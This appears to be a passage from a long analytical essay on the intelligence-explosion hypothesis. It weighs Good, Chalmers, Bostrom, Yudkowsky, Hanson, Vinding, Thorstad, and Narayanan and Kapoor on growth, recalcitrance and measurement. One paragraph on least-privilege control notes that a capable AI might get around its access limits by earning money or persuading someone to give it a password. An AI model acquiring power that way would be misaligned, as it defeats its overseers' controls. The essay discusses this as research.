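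Two participants in an online forum argued over whether this works. One had raised the money objection using the example of a gift of a billion dollars, and the other gave Legg and Hutter's answer. The objector replied that the sentence people quote requires only success in "a wide range of environments". A billion dollars would help almost anyone in any job or country between 1900 and 2020, which is surely a wide range. It would help in more situations than knowing the birth dates of American presidents, although people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. The objector also mentioned charisma and physical strength, which help with many goals and seem to be properties of the person, not of the surroundings.

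The defender answered that the formula evaluates learning algorithms, which could have social skills but can't sensibly be called physically strong. The objector accepted that the full mathematical version excludes money, but pointed out that people usually quote the one-sentence version without the assumptions that make it work. The defender granted that the boundary blurs for agents that are physically part of the world they act in.

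Every real agent is part of the world, and for machines it is unclear whether the hardware belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. A program that searches until a deadline, like the chess program with a ten-second limit, makes better choices in a large data centre than on a laptop. Universal intelligence depends on those choices, so the data centre raises the program's score. Ten billion dollars could therefore raise the score a great deal if spent on chips, but not if spent on yachts. Treating the chips as part of the surroundings would imply that a person's neurons are too, which makes it hard to say why a brain injury makes anyone less intelligent.

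### Individual ability and the ability to achieve goals

In 2022 Vinding suggested that "intelligence" covers two different things. One is individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is the goal-achievement definition. Individual ability contributes to achieving goals, but building a skyscraper or reaching the Moon also takes cranes, rockets, factories, laws and many thousands of other people.

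Vinding thinks much of the disagreement about the future of AI stems from different views of how much of the ability to achieve goals comes from individual cognition. He describes two models at opposite ends of a range, Model 1 and Model 2, which are easier to remember as "the cognition model" and "the bottleneck model".

| | Cognition model | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the ability to achieve goals comes from individual cognition | A very large part | A rather modest part |
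| What holds back economic and technological growth | Human cognitive ability, far more than anything else | Many things, including cognitive ability, hardware, energy and manufacturing |
| How machines overtake the human abilities that matter most for growth | Suddenly, perhaps within weeks or months | Gradually, over decades or even centuries |
| What happens to growth | The economy doubles within months or weeks, or faster | Growth continues roughly along existing trends |

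Vinding thinks that Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly hold something like the cognition model, and that Chollet holds something like the bottleneck model. Hanson fits neither very well, since he expects explosively fast growth but thinks many AI systems will share in it, without one pulling far ahead of the others.

The two models give different forecasts for what happens after machines surpass people at thinking. If thinking was nearly the only thing in short supply, everything can then speed up, including the work of building better machines. If twenty other things were also in short supply, one of them soon limits progress. Vinding imagines a million times as many agents writing software and expects hardware production and energy to become the limits almost at once. In that case, an intelligence explosion depends on whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

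*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a rough calculation that shows the appeal of both models. If machines can do half the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other half, which is loosely like doubling the number of researchers. At 90% it is like having ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain comes at the end, so decades of gradual automation could have little visible effect and still be followed by a sudden jump. This partly answers Vinding's challenge to the cognition model, which is to explain why surpassing people at planning or programming should do more for growth than surpassing them at arithmetic did. But in the same calculation, once machines do 100% of the research, the limit becomes the cost and supply of chips to run them on, as the bottleneck model would predict.

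Vinding also argues from history. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, and in some groups perhaps 15% to 20% larger, yet they had almost no economic growth. The change since then has been in culture and tools. In a separate essay, *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding objects to the common idea that machines will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and can beat them at some video games. The main differences are language and the habit of improving on the tools of earlier generations, and Vinding regards both as steps from nothing to something that can be taken only once.

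The argument shows that a good brain is not enough, but it doesn't show that a better brain would make little difference. A chimpanzee in a university library can't use the books. Human culture depended on something in individual human brains, as Vinding acknowledges when he says that any educated person can learn physics and no chimpanzee can. Instead of starting from stone tools, a machine could also use every book, laboratory and factory that its owners chose to give it.

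### Firms that already improve themselves

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, superhuman intelligences already exist. The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, says they are all around us, in the form of people working together with computers and shared stores of knowledge. The chipmaker Intel, for example, can design a modern processor, which no single person could do.

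Intel also improves itself. Its engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips make faster computers, which can run better simulations and do more of the design work on the next chip. This loop is supposed to produce an intelligence explosion, and Intel has repeated it for decades. Intel grew very large, but Naam observes that its growth slowed as it got bigger, as did Google's. He concludes that self-improvement doesn't always lead to runaway growth, because other forces counteract it.

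Keeping the loop going also became harder. *Summary*, a digest of a philosophical critique of the singularity hypothesis, cites an estimate that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses the example of a factory that spends $10 million a year making widgets to show why a loop can fade. If $5 million of research makes the process 3% more efficient, the factory saves $300,000 a year. The research then takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, leaving no surplus to fund faster research. The essay adds that teachers teach future teachers without causing runaway growth in teaching ability.

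The obvious reply is that a company can't copy or redesign its employees' minds. Faster computers help Intel's engineers, but the engineers' brains stay the same from one chip to the next. If Intel needs more engineers, it has to compete for people who took about twenty years to grow up and train, and who then work perhaps eight hours a day. A company made of software could copy its best engineer overnight, for the cost of the computers to run the copy. It could also try to improve that engineer. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in a passage that Vinding quotes, treat this as the central point, because a machine that improves itself improves "the intelligence that does the improving".

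The loop could also run faster. Designing a processor and building the factory for it takes years, while a change to software might take days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the time each trip around the loop takes as pivotal but neglected.

Naam would probably not think this settles the matter. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate between Naam and the journalist George Dvorsky, both agree that smarter-than-human machines are possible. But Naam stresses that steady progress on many interesting problems needs exponentially more computing, and remarks that corporations, which he calls superhuman intelligences, "don't seem to have gone through a fast takeoff". Dvorsky answers that growth need not be infinite to cause trouble, since a rise from nothing to a very high level in a short time would be enough. He adds that this rise might come from a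 population of narrow expert systems.

Intel is therefore good evidence against the claim that any superhuman agent able to improve itself will set off an intelligence explosion, but much weaker evidence about an agent that can copy and rewrite the part that does the thinking. Anyone who uses the goal-achievement definition without excluding organisations has to accept that smarter-than-human agents appeared long ago and that no explosion followed. Bostrom avoids this conclusion because he doesn't count companies as superintelligences.

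### What growth rates show

Vinding's main evidence for the bottleneck model is that growth has slowed while computers have improved. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. It doubled roughly three times after 1960 but ended up growing more slowly, whereas three doublings had always left it growing faster in earlier history. The fastest supercomputers fell an order of magnitude behind their 1993–2013 trend. Many machines also have little room left for improvement. Electric motors and pumps, for example, already turn around 90% of their energy into useful work. Vinding puts the chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in less than a year at under 20%.

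One reader objected that progress usually comes from new technologies, so it matters little that electric motors are nearly perfect if somebody invents a better source of energy. The reader also suggested that growth may have slowed because population growth did. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and machines that do the work of people could restore it.

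Vinding pointed to the number of industrial robots, which was growing by only about 12% a year. The reader thought this was weak evidence about future robots. When a new technology is still worse than the old one but improving faster, its use will jump once it becomes better, and its earlier growth doesn't predict that jump. Forecasters in 1975 would have learned more about personal computers from the falling price of chips than from sales. Vinding answered that machines have long been overtaking people one task at a time, rather than all at once.

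More recent economic figures fit Vinding's trend. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, compared with an average of 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. The fund's method gives slightly higher figures than the data Vinding used. At 3.2% a year the economy takes about 22 years to double, whereas an economy that doubled every two months would grow by 6,300% a year.

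The supercomputer trend has also continued. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list in November 2025, was about 1.6 times as fast as Frontier, which led the list in June 2022. At the pace of 1993 to 2013, it would have been about nine times as fast. This comparison has become less informative because AI companies put much of their money into data centres that don't appear on the list.

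Vinding's prediction about AI itself was less accurate. In 2023 he added that rising costs, slow computer memory and a shortage of training text would probably slow the relative growth of AI capabilities within a few years. Instead, by the end of 2026 AI systems were settling mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

So machines have become much better at thinking while the world economy has kept growing at its usual pace. The bottleneck model predicts this, but so does the calculation about automated research, for any time before machines can do nearly all of the work. In Hong's tests, the leading models still fell short of the standard for Epoch AI's own staff. The growth figures are therefore evidence against versions of the cognition model in which each new superhuman ability speeds up the economy, but they aren't yet much evidence about versions in which almost all of the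 speed-up depends on the last few abilities.

### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests replacing the word "intelligence" in these arguments with "capability" and "power". Capability is what an AI system is able to do, and power is the ability to change one's environment. This distinction resolves the puzzle of Muehlhauser's gift, because ten billion dollars would give him more power without changing his capabilities.

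Like Vinding, they argue that people owe their power to technology more than to biology. We can alter the planet's climate, and compared with people who had no technology we are already "superintelligent". They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. On this view, a machine should be compared with a person who can use the same machine.

Comparing a machine with a human who can use it is a reasonable standard for many jobs. A doctor with a diagnostic program may well do better than either alone, and patients care about the result. But by this standard, the machine can never win when the human can simply accept its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than leave every move to it. The pair then plays as well as the computer, but this is no evidence that the human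 is as good at chess, because the computer chose every move.

Their stronger claim is that chess is unusual. They accept that people are slow, but think few real tasks depend on extreme speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they think people can build narrow automatic tools. They also think trained people already perform close to the limit in many other fields, because the rest is chance. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

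It is hard to know in advance where such limits lie. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to the essay, and a reader commenting on that reply summarises the group's objection as being that every field has had geniuses who seemed to mark the limit of human potential until someone better came along. The reader defends Narayanan and Kapoor by saying that they allow for small improvements, as when a new generation of athletes runs the mile a few seconds faster. Chess supports both sides. Vinding reports that the best human rating is 2,882 and that estimates for perfect play are around 3,600, while beginners start at about 300. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 1.5% against them, so even a player fairly close to the limit can lose almost every game against perfect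 play.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts the essay's points about slow adoption and the gap between test scores and practical usefulness, but denies that they make AI normal. A technology can spread gradually and still change human life more than any before it. Narayanan and Kapoor never said that the effects would be small. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis as saying that a long causal chain connects more capable AI to its effects on society, and that the benefits and risks come when people use the systems.

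That chain is where they hope to keep control. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and would rather stop capable systems from gaining power than rely on powerful ones having the right goals. One of their methods comes from computer security, where each program gets access only to what its task requires. A system that manages invoices can read them but can't move money, however capable it becomes. This works as long as the system can't acquire power by itself, but a sufficiently capable one might earn money or persuade someone to give it a password. Whether it could persuade someone depends largely on how accurate their prediction about persuasion is.

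## Whether a smarter machine can build a smarter one

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to keep becoming more capable. How quickly they improve depends partly on whether they can take over the work of improving AI. I. J. Good thought that a machine smarter than every human would do this work better than humans can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The idea still shapes research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, argues that people should start preparing now for its effects.

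### Good's inference

Good's argument takes up a few lines. Written out in steps, roughly as Chalmers reconstructs it, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
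5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each one after it.
6. So if every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever better machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is Good's definition, and hardly anyone would dispute step 2. Step 3 follows from them. Good needs no evidence that a very intelligent machine would be a good engineer, because his definition already includes engineering. A machine could therefore be extraordinary at everything else and still not meet it.

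Being better at achieving goals on average doesn't guarantee step 3. Suppose there are ten equally important activities, one of which is designing machines. A person scores 50 at all ten, while a machine scores 80 at nine of them and 20 at design. The machine has the higher average, 74 to 50, but it would design a worse successor than the person would.

Being faster doesn't guarantee that a machine can build a smarter one either. If a machine designs exactly as well as its human builders but a hundred times faster, it can repeat two years of their work in about a week, and the result is another machine like itself. With decades of extra thinking time it might find a better design, but that is a separate claim, because the argument for a speed explosion is only about pace.

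Muehlhauser and Salamon close this gap by assuming design ability from the start. In the passage that Vinding quotes, the loop begins when programmers build an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". Overall intelligence then hardly matters, because a program that was hopeless at chess and conversation could start the process if it designed AI systems better than people do. Chalmers likewise notes that the process could in principle start below the human level. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom's arguments, also grants that any single figure for the "overall intelligence" of a system like Deep Blue hides important skills and deficits.

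Step 4 has a weakness too. Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", but organisations build AI systems, and a machine that surpasses each engineer in a firm of thousands doesn't necessarily surpass the firm. The machine's owners could run thousands of copies, which might well be enough to surpass it, but the explosion would then depend on the supply of computers as well as on the machine's intelligence.

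Building a smarter machine also requires that a better design exists. Nobody can improve on a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. Chalmers accepts that physics may limit how intelligent anything can be, but he sees little reason to think humans are near that limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. This is a good argument that the first few steps beyond human intelligence are possible.

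Even if every step holds, surpassing human designers doesn't determine how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build. The next machine might be only slightly better and take a century to build.

### How much better each generation would be

Chalmers tries to fill this gap with the proportionality thesis, the premise that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker could design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design. Chalmers needs this premise to argue that a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human would lead to one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

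Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that case with steady gains and with gains that shrink more gradually, all from a starting level of 1.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is nine-tenths of the last | Each gain is half of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
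| 5 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| Limit | none | 2.65 | 1.21 |

With steady gains, the machines pass 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. They never get beyond about 1.21 times with halving gains, because 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches that number. Every machine in all three columns is more intelligent than its maker, as Good's argument requires, but an endless series of such machines can still end up only slightly above the starting level.

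Having no ceiling isn't enough for an explosion either. If the gains were 10%, then half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but it would take more than 600 generations just to double. The length of a generation also matters. Forty-nine generations take less than a year if each lasts a week, and almost a century if each lasts two years.

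Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which he suggests might mean 100 times human intelligence. This premise is considerably more modest than one that covers every possible machine forever, but it still requires dozens of successful generations in a row. It also presupposes a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something.

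How people build the first machine also matters. Chalmers argues that they can go beyond the human level if they use an "extendible" method, one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain into a computer is not obviously extendible, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent than the original. People could run the copy faster or experiment with changes to it, but they would still need some idea of which changes would help.

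### Arguing without a measure of intelligence

Critics such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that a single scale of intelligence exists. Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't require one. It needs a self-amplifying ability, which he calls G. This means that people can build systems with more G than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. His example is programming ability. If people score 100 at programming and can build a system that scores 110, that system must be able to build one that scores at least 121, which must be able to build one that scores at least 133.

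Runaway programming ability would be of limited interest by itself, so Chalmers adds an ability that people care about, H, such as the ability to do science. H can grow more slowly than G, as long as a high enough G brings any level of H within reach. If a hundredfold rise in H took a thousandfold rise in G, a 10% gain in G per generation would achieve it in 73 generations.

Machines might improve explosively at programming without improving as much in other abilities. Chalmers finds it less plausible that happiness would increase with design ability than that scientific ability would. But he points out that a better designer might be better at creating happy systems even if it were no happier itself, and the same could be true of many other traits.

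This version answers the objection that intelligence isn't one quantity. It also makes the argument easier to test, because anyone who uses it has to name an ability and show that having more of it helps a system gain still more. Measurement is still a problem, because programming is also a bundle of skills. A system might write short programs brilliantly and organise large ones badly, and whether it scores 110 or 90 depends on how much each skill counts.

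Both versions assume that machines able to build smarter successors will do so. Chalmers thinks this is where an explosion is most likely to fail. People might prevent it, or the machines might not want to build successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way or because they are intelligent enough to see that a more powerful successor would not be in their interests.

### What Turing's example supports

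Chalmers doesn't argue for the proportionality thesis at length. He expects a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that increase the next generation's abilities by well over 10%. As an example, he suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designed "nothing of importance".

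In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing. New fields offer easy discoveries and have not yet reached their resource limits. Sceptics can accept that the proportionality thesis held in Turing's day and still doubt that it will hold through dozens of generations of self-improvement.

Population growth shows how badly such a projection can go wrong. The world had 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad cites United Nations projections that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A blog post at Econlib (2013) argues that real-world self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, and adds that even very intelligent people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to become more intelligent.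 The second point is weak evidence about machines, because those people couldn't rewrite their brains.

Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that more intelligence brings more design ability. If Chalmers talked only about design ability instead, the example would have to show that a slightly better designer produced something with much greater design ability. But it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. Inventing a computer seems to be evidence that he was far better.

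These objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much direct support, but they don't show that it is false. Chalmers thinks there is a reasonable initial case for the thesis, and that opponents should explain which part of the argument fails. Thorstad thinks the burden of proof falls on proponents, because sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

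### Harder problems and slow parts

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the gains to shrink, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish in shallow water are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research has also become less productive in chips and in agriculture, where rich countries raised their spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

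A defender can reply that the researchers in these examples stayed about as intelligent while their problems got harder, whereas in an intelligence explosion the researchers would improve too. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the problem, whoever is working on it. This is true, but more intelligent researchers can still find ideas that are harder to reach, so the outcome depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

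Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last and does design work 10% faster. If each new generation also takes 10% more work to design, it takes as long as the one before. If it takes only 5% more work, then after fifty generations, designing a new one takes about a tenth of the original time. If it takes 15% more, designing a new one takes about nine times as long as it did at first. A small difference between the two rates therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows nearly to a halt, and we can't tell which to expect from falling research productivity alone. Forecasters now try to estimate these rates for AI research.

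Thorstad's other main reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. Self-improvement might have many such bottlenecks. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms for so long that there may not be much left to gain, and new hardware requires mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

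The argument is strong against an explosion that takes days but weaker against one that takes years, because people and machines can often find a way around a bottleneck given time. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but expects the available energy to last for many generations of machines. He also thinks a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion even if intelligence rose only a little.

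### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom puts this race into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power here means the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, which is different from Yudkowsky's measure of the same name. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. A team that supplies 100 units of effort a year when recalcitrance is 10 gains 10 units of intelligence a year.

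At first, people supply all the effort. Once the machine contributes to its own design, effort increases with its intelligence, and the result depends on how recalcitrance changes. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out what happens if recalcitrance stays constant or increases with intelligence, and Bostrom considers a case where it falls. In the simplified version below, the machine starts with an intelligence of 100, supplies effort equal to its intelligence, and initially gains 10 units a year.

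| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Intelligence after 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 10 years | 190 | 200 |
| stays constant | about 7 years | 246 | 272 |
| falls in inverse proportion | 5 years | 1,000 | infinite |

Benthall does not consider the steady growth in the first row an explosion. The second row shows ordinary exponential growth, which could be quite slow if the initial rate were low. Only the growth in the third row becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Thorstad, in Bostrom's example of this kind, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

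Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. After people copy one human brain into a computer, they might quickly find ways to simplify the copy, or add copies of other brains. A machine that has learned from a small collection of texts could read the whole Library of Congress. Its owners could buy more hardware. A weak system might need only one more insight to become superintelligent, or a system might suddenly become good enough at general reasoning to reason about itself.

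Thorstad finds the first three of these plausible but doubts that they add up to an explosion. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example, and its benefits have been limited. But no individual human has read all of it, and a mind that could connect everything in it might notice much that specialists miss. Thorstad's criticism of the remaining two is harder to answer. One insight could be enough, but Bostrom gives no evidence that this is likely.

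Bostrom bases the case for falling recalcitrance on Moore's law. Suppose the same amount of effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. If the first doubling adds one unit, the second adds two and the third adds four. The effort needed per unit therefore halves with each doubling, as in the third row of the table.

Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since doubling the capacity of chips took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. But that increase is in the effort per doubling, and recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is the effort per unit of capacity. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-millionfold over that period, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If machines had supplied effort in proportion to capacity, the formula would still give growth faster than exponential.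 Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence doesn't rise in step with computing power, so we can't infer the recalcitrance of intelligence from a law about chips.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asks how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. *New report*, the announcement of his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, frames the question as whether this process will "die out or blow up".

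Suppose every improvement enables the AI to find another that is k times as large. If k is 0.9, a first improvement of one unit leads to others of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total never exceeds ten units. If k is 1.1, the total has no limit. People have improved their tools with the help of other tools for thousands of years without runaway growth in any one group, so Yudkowsky needs a reason to expect a higher k for AI.

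In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about a historical test case. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 that a team could build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. But it never became radically more productive, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small AI project should do any better.

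Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the part of the work that mattered most. If a tool improves something by 50%, and that thing accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team gets only 2.5% better. If it accounts for half, the team gets 25% better and is much more likely to find the next improvement. Copying and pasting saves time, but it doesn't help anyone come up with a good argument. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of reasoning would improve the main part of the work.

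This explains why Engelbart's loop faded and why an AI's might do better, but it doesn't show that k would be above 1. An AI might gain 25% from its first redesign, 10% from the next and 1% from the one after that.

Yudkowsky looks for evidence of high returns in human evolution. Brains take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, so natural selection should enlarge them only while the benefit of a little more brain outweighs the extra energy it needs. Our ancestors' brains kept getting larger for a very long time. Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of extra brain was rising, presumably because brains had become better wired. On this view, improvements in design made further growth more worthwhile, which is the pattern an intelligence explosion requires.

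The trend toward larger brains has other possible explanations. Better food might have made it easier to meet a large brain's energy needs. Hanson thinks the main human advantage was culture, which lets each generation keep what earlier ones learned. If so, larger brains might have become more useful because there was more to learn from other people, and the trend would show little about how much can be gained by redesigning a single mind in isolation.

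Yudkowsky also argues that the many specific mistakes people make in reasoning suggest that much better designs are possible. Hanson replies that any mind has to sacrifice some accuracy for speed and economy, and that it isn't clear how much these mistakes harm people in ordinary life. Both have a point. A machine with cheap computing could reason more carefully than a person, but that is not the same as having a new design.

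Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that an AI that improves itself from a very low level to that of a very smart human will not stop there. He argues that by then it would understand its own workings well enough to rewrite a leading AI textbook, and its progress would speed up. He is right that it would be odd for self-improvement to stop at the human level, since nothing about machines makes that level special. But it could stop somewhat above that level or below it.

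### Which abilities have to improve

Benthall thinks the discussion becomes easier if it covers only the abilities that help a system raise its own intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is broader, covering virtually all domains of interest. If any ability essential to self-improvement is very hard to improve, there will be no intelligence explosion, however well the machine does at other tasks.

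The ability Benthall examines is prediction. A system needs it for almost everything, including working out whether a change to its own code will help. Benthall models prediction with Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence comes in:

P(hypothesis given data) = P(data given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data).

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and three tosses all come up heads. A two-headed coin would always give this result, and a fair coin would give it with a probability of 1/8, so the probability that the coin has two heads rises from 50% to about 89%. A more intelligent machine couldn't justify a more confident answer from those three tosses. It would need someone to toss the coin again, and a fourth head would raise the probability to about 94%.

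On this model, a system could try to improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior (what it believes before seeing any data), because any good reason for changing those beliefs would itself be data. It can collect better data, but this requires contact with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting itself and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If those become harder to obtain as it grows, recalcitrance will rise and growth will not be explosive.

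Narrowing the question in this way is useful, and it explains better than most accounts why a machine can't become superintelligent just by thinking, without new data. But knowing that a limit exists is little help in judging how far away it is. Applying Bayes's rule exactly to many complicated hypotheses is far beyond any real computer, so actual systems use rough approximations and may have much room to improve. A machine can also pass on what it has learned to its successor, which would then start with a better prior, even though the knowledge originally came from data. Some fields need almost no new data. For example, a mathematician who has the axioms can keep proving theorems without further observations. Benthall doesn't consider the argument decisive.

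### The betterness explosion

Hanson raises a more basic objection in *The Betterness Explosion*, a blog post from June 2011. He argues that "intelligence" may not name anything a machine could improve as a whole. He imagines that somebody discovers a general theory of how to make things better and uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself. After a few rounds, this person can make better businesses, weapons and political campaigns, and soon rules the world.

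Nobody worries about this, because "better" is only a word for many unrelated improvements. We have no reason to expect one theory to explain both a better cup of tea and a better car. Hanson suspects that intelligence is similar. Calling a mind intelligent may only mean that it does well at many mental tasks, each of which relies on many separate parts. If so, no single part would make a mind more intelligent in general, and an AI would have to improve thousands of things one at a time, as people do now.

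The goal-achievement definition is particularly open to this objection because it identifies intelligence by results across many goals and leaves open whether those results have a common cause. The definition does not imply that a machine that is better at achieving goals has more of one underlying quantity, or that it can use this quantity to produce still more. Those conclusions require an additional claim about how minds work.

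Defenders can answer that mental tasks have more in common than tea and cars do. Learning from examples, remembering and searching through possibilities help with both chemistry and chess, so a better way of doing any of them could improve performance on many tasks at once. Yudkowsky takes the common factor in human test scores as a sign that such general improvements exist. Hanson replies that the common factor could also come from overlapping skills, as Krakauer notes too, or from a better supply of some chemical resource in some brains. He sees little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a different brain architecture.

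Hanson accepts that superintelligent machines will exist, but he expects their abilities to come mostly from vast knowledge and computing power, with only a small contribution from general insights into how to think. He mainly disputes the "local" explosion, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture and its system then improves very quickly (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He cites research on innovation that finds that most of the value comes from many small advances and that very broad ones are rare.

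Yudkowsky objects that this research has only studied human minds. Economic models of growth allow for more people and better tools, but not for researchers whose brains become faster or better designed. Hanson agrees that machines able to redesign themselves would be something new. He adds that many new factors have appeared over the last few million years, but that growth has made a large and lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

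Hanson's case is stronger against one project overtaking the world than against machines speeding up progress everywhere. Even if better AI requires thousands of small discoveries, machines might make them much faster than people do. But the gains would arrive a little at a time, so competitors would have more chances to copy them.

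## How the choice of scale changes the growth curve

Phrases such as "10% more intelligent" and "100 times human intelligence" appear in arguments for an intelligence explosion. Such comparisons make sense for length, because a centimetre is the same size everywhere on a ruler and zero means no length at all. Intelligence may have neither an agreed unit nor a zero. If so, two people who agree about everything each machine can do could still draw growth curves with quite different shapes.

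### Order, distance and zero

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as loudness. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that measurement takes several forms and each supports different conclusions.

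An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things it ranks. Geologists rate the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 by seeing which mineral scratches which. Talc gets 1, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but 2, 7 and 100 would give the same order. Such a replacement is called a monotone transformation. It keeps the order of all scores but may change the distances between them.

On an interval scale, differences between values are also meaningful. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit (50 to 68, and 68 to 86). But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because both scales set zero at an arbitrary point. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, even when both are measured in inches.

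| Scale | Example | What can change without loss | Claim about machines that it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Everything except the order | "B is smarter than A" |
| Interval | Celsius temperatures, calendar dates | The zero and the size of the unit | "Machines are improving faster every year" |
| Ratio | Length, weight, number of eggs | The size of the unit | "B is a thousand times smarter than A" |

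If a company's models score 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, progress seems to be accelerating, because the gains are 10 and then 20. But if the scores show only which model is better, 10, 30 and 40 would be equally valid, and progress would seem to be slowing down.

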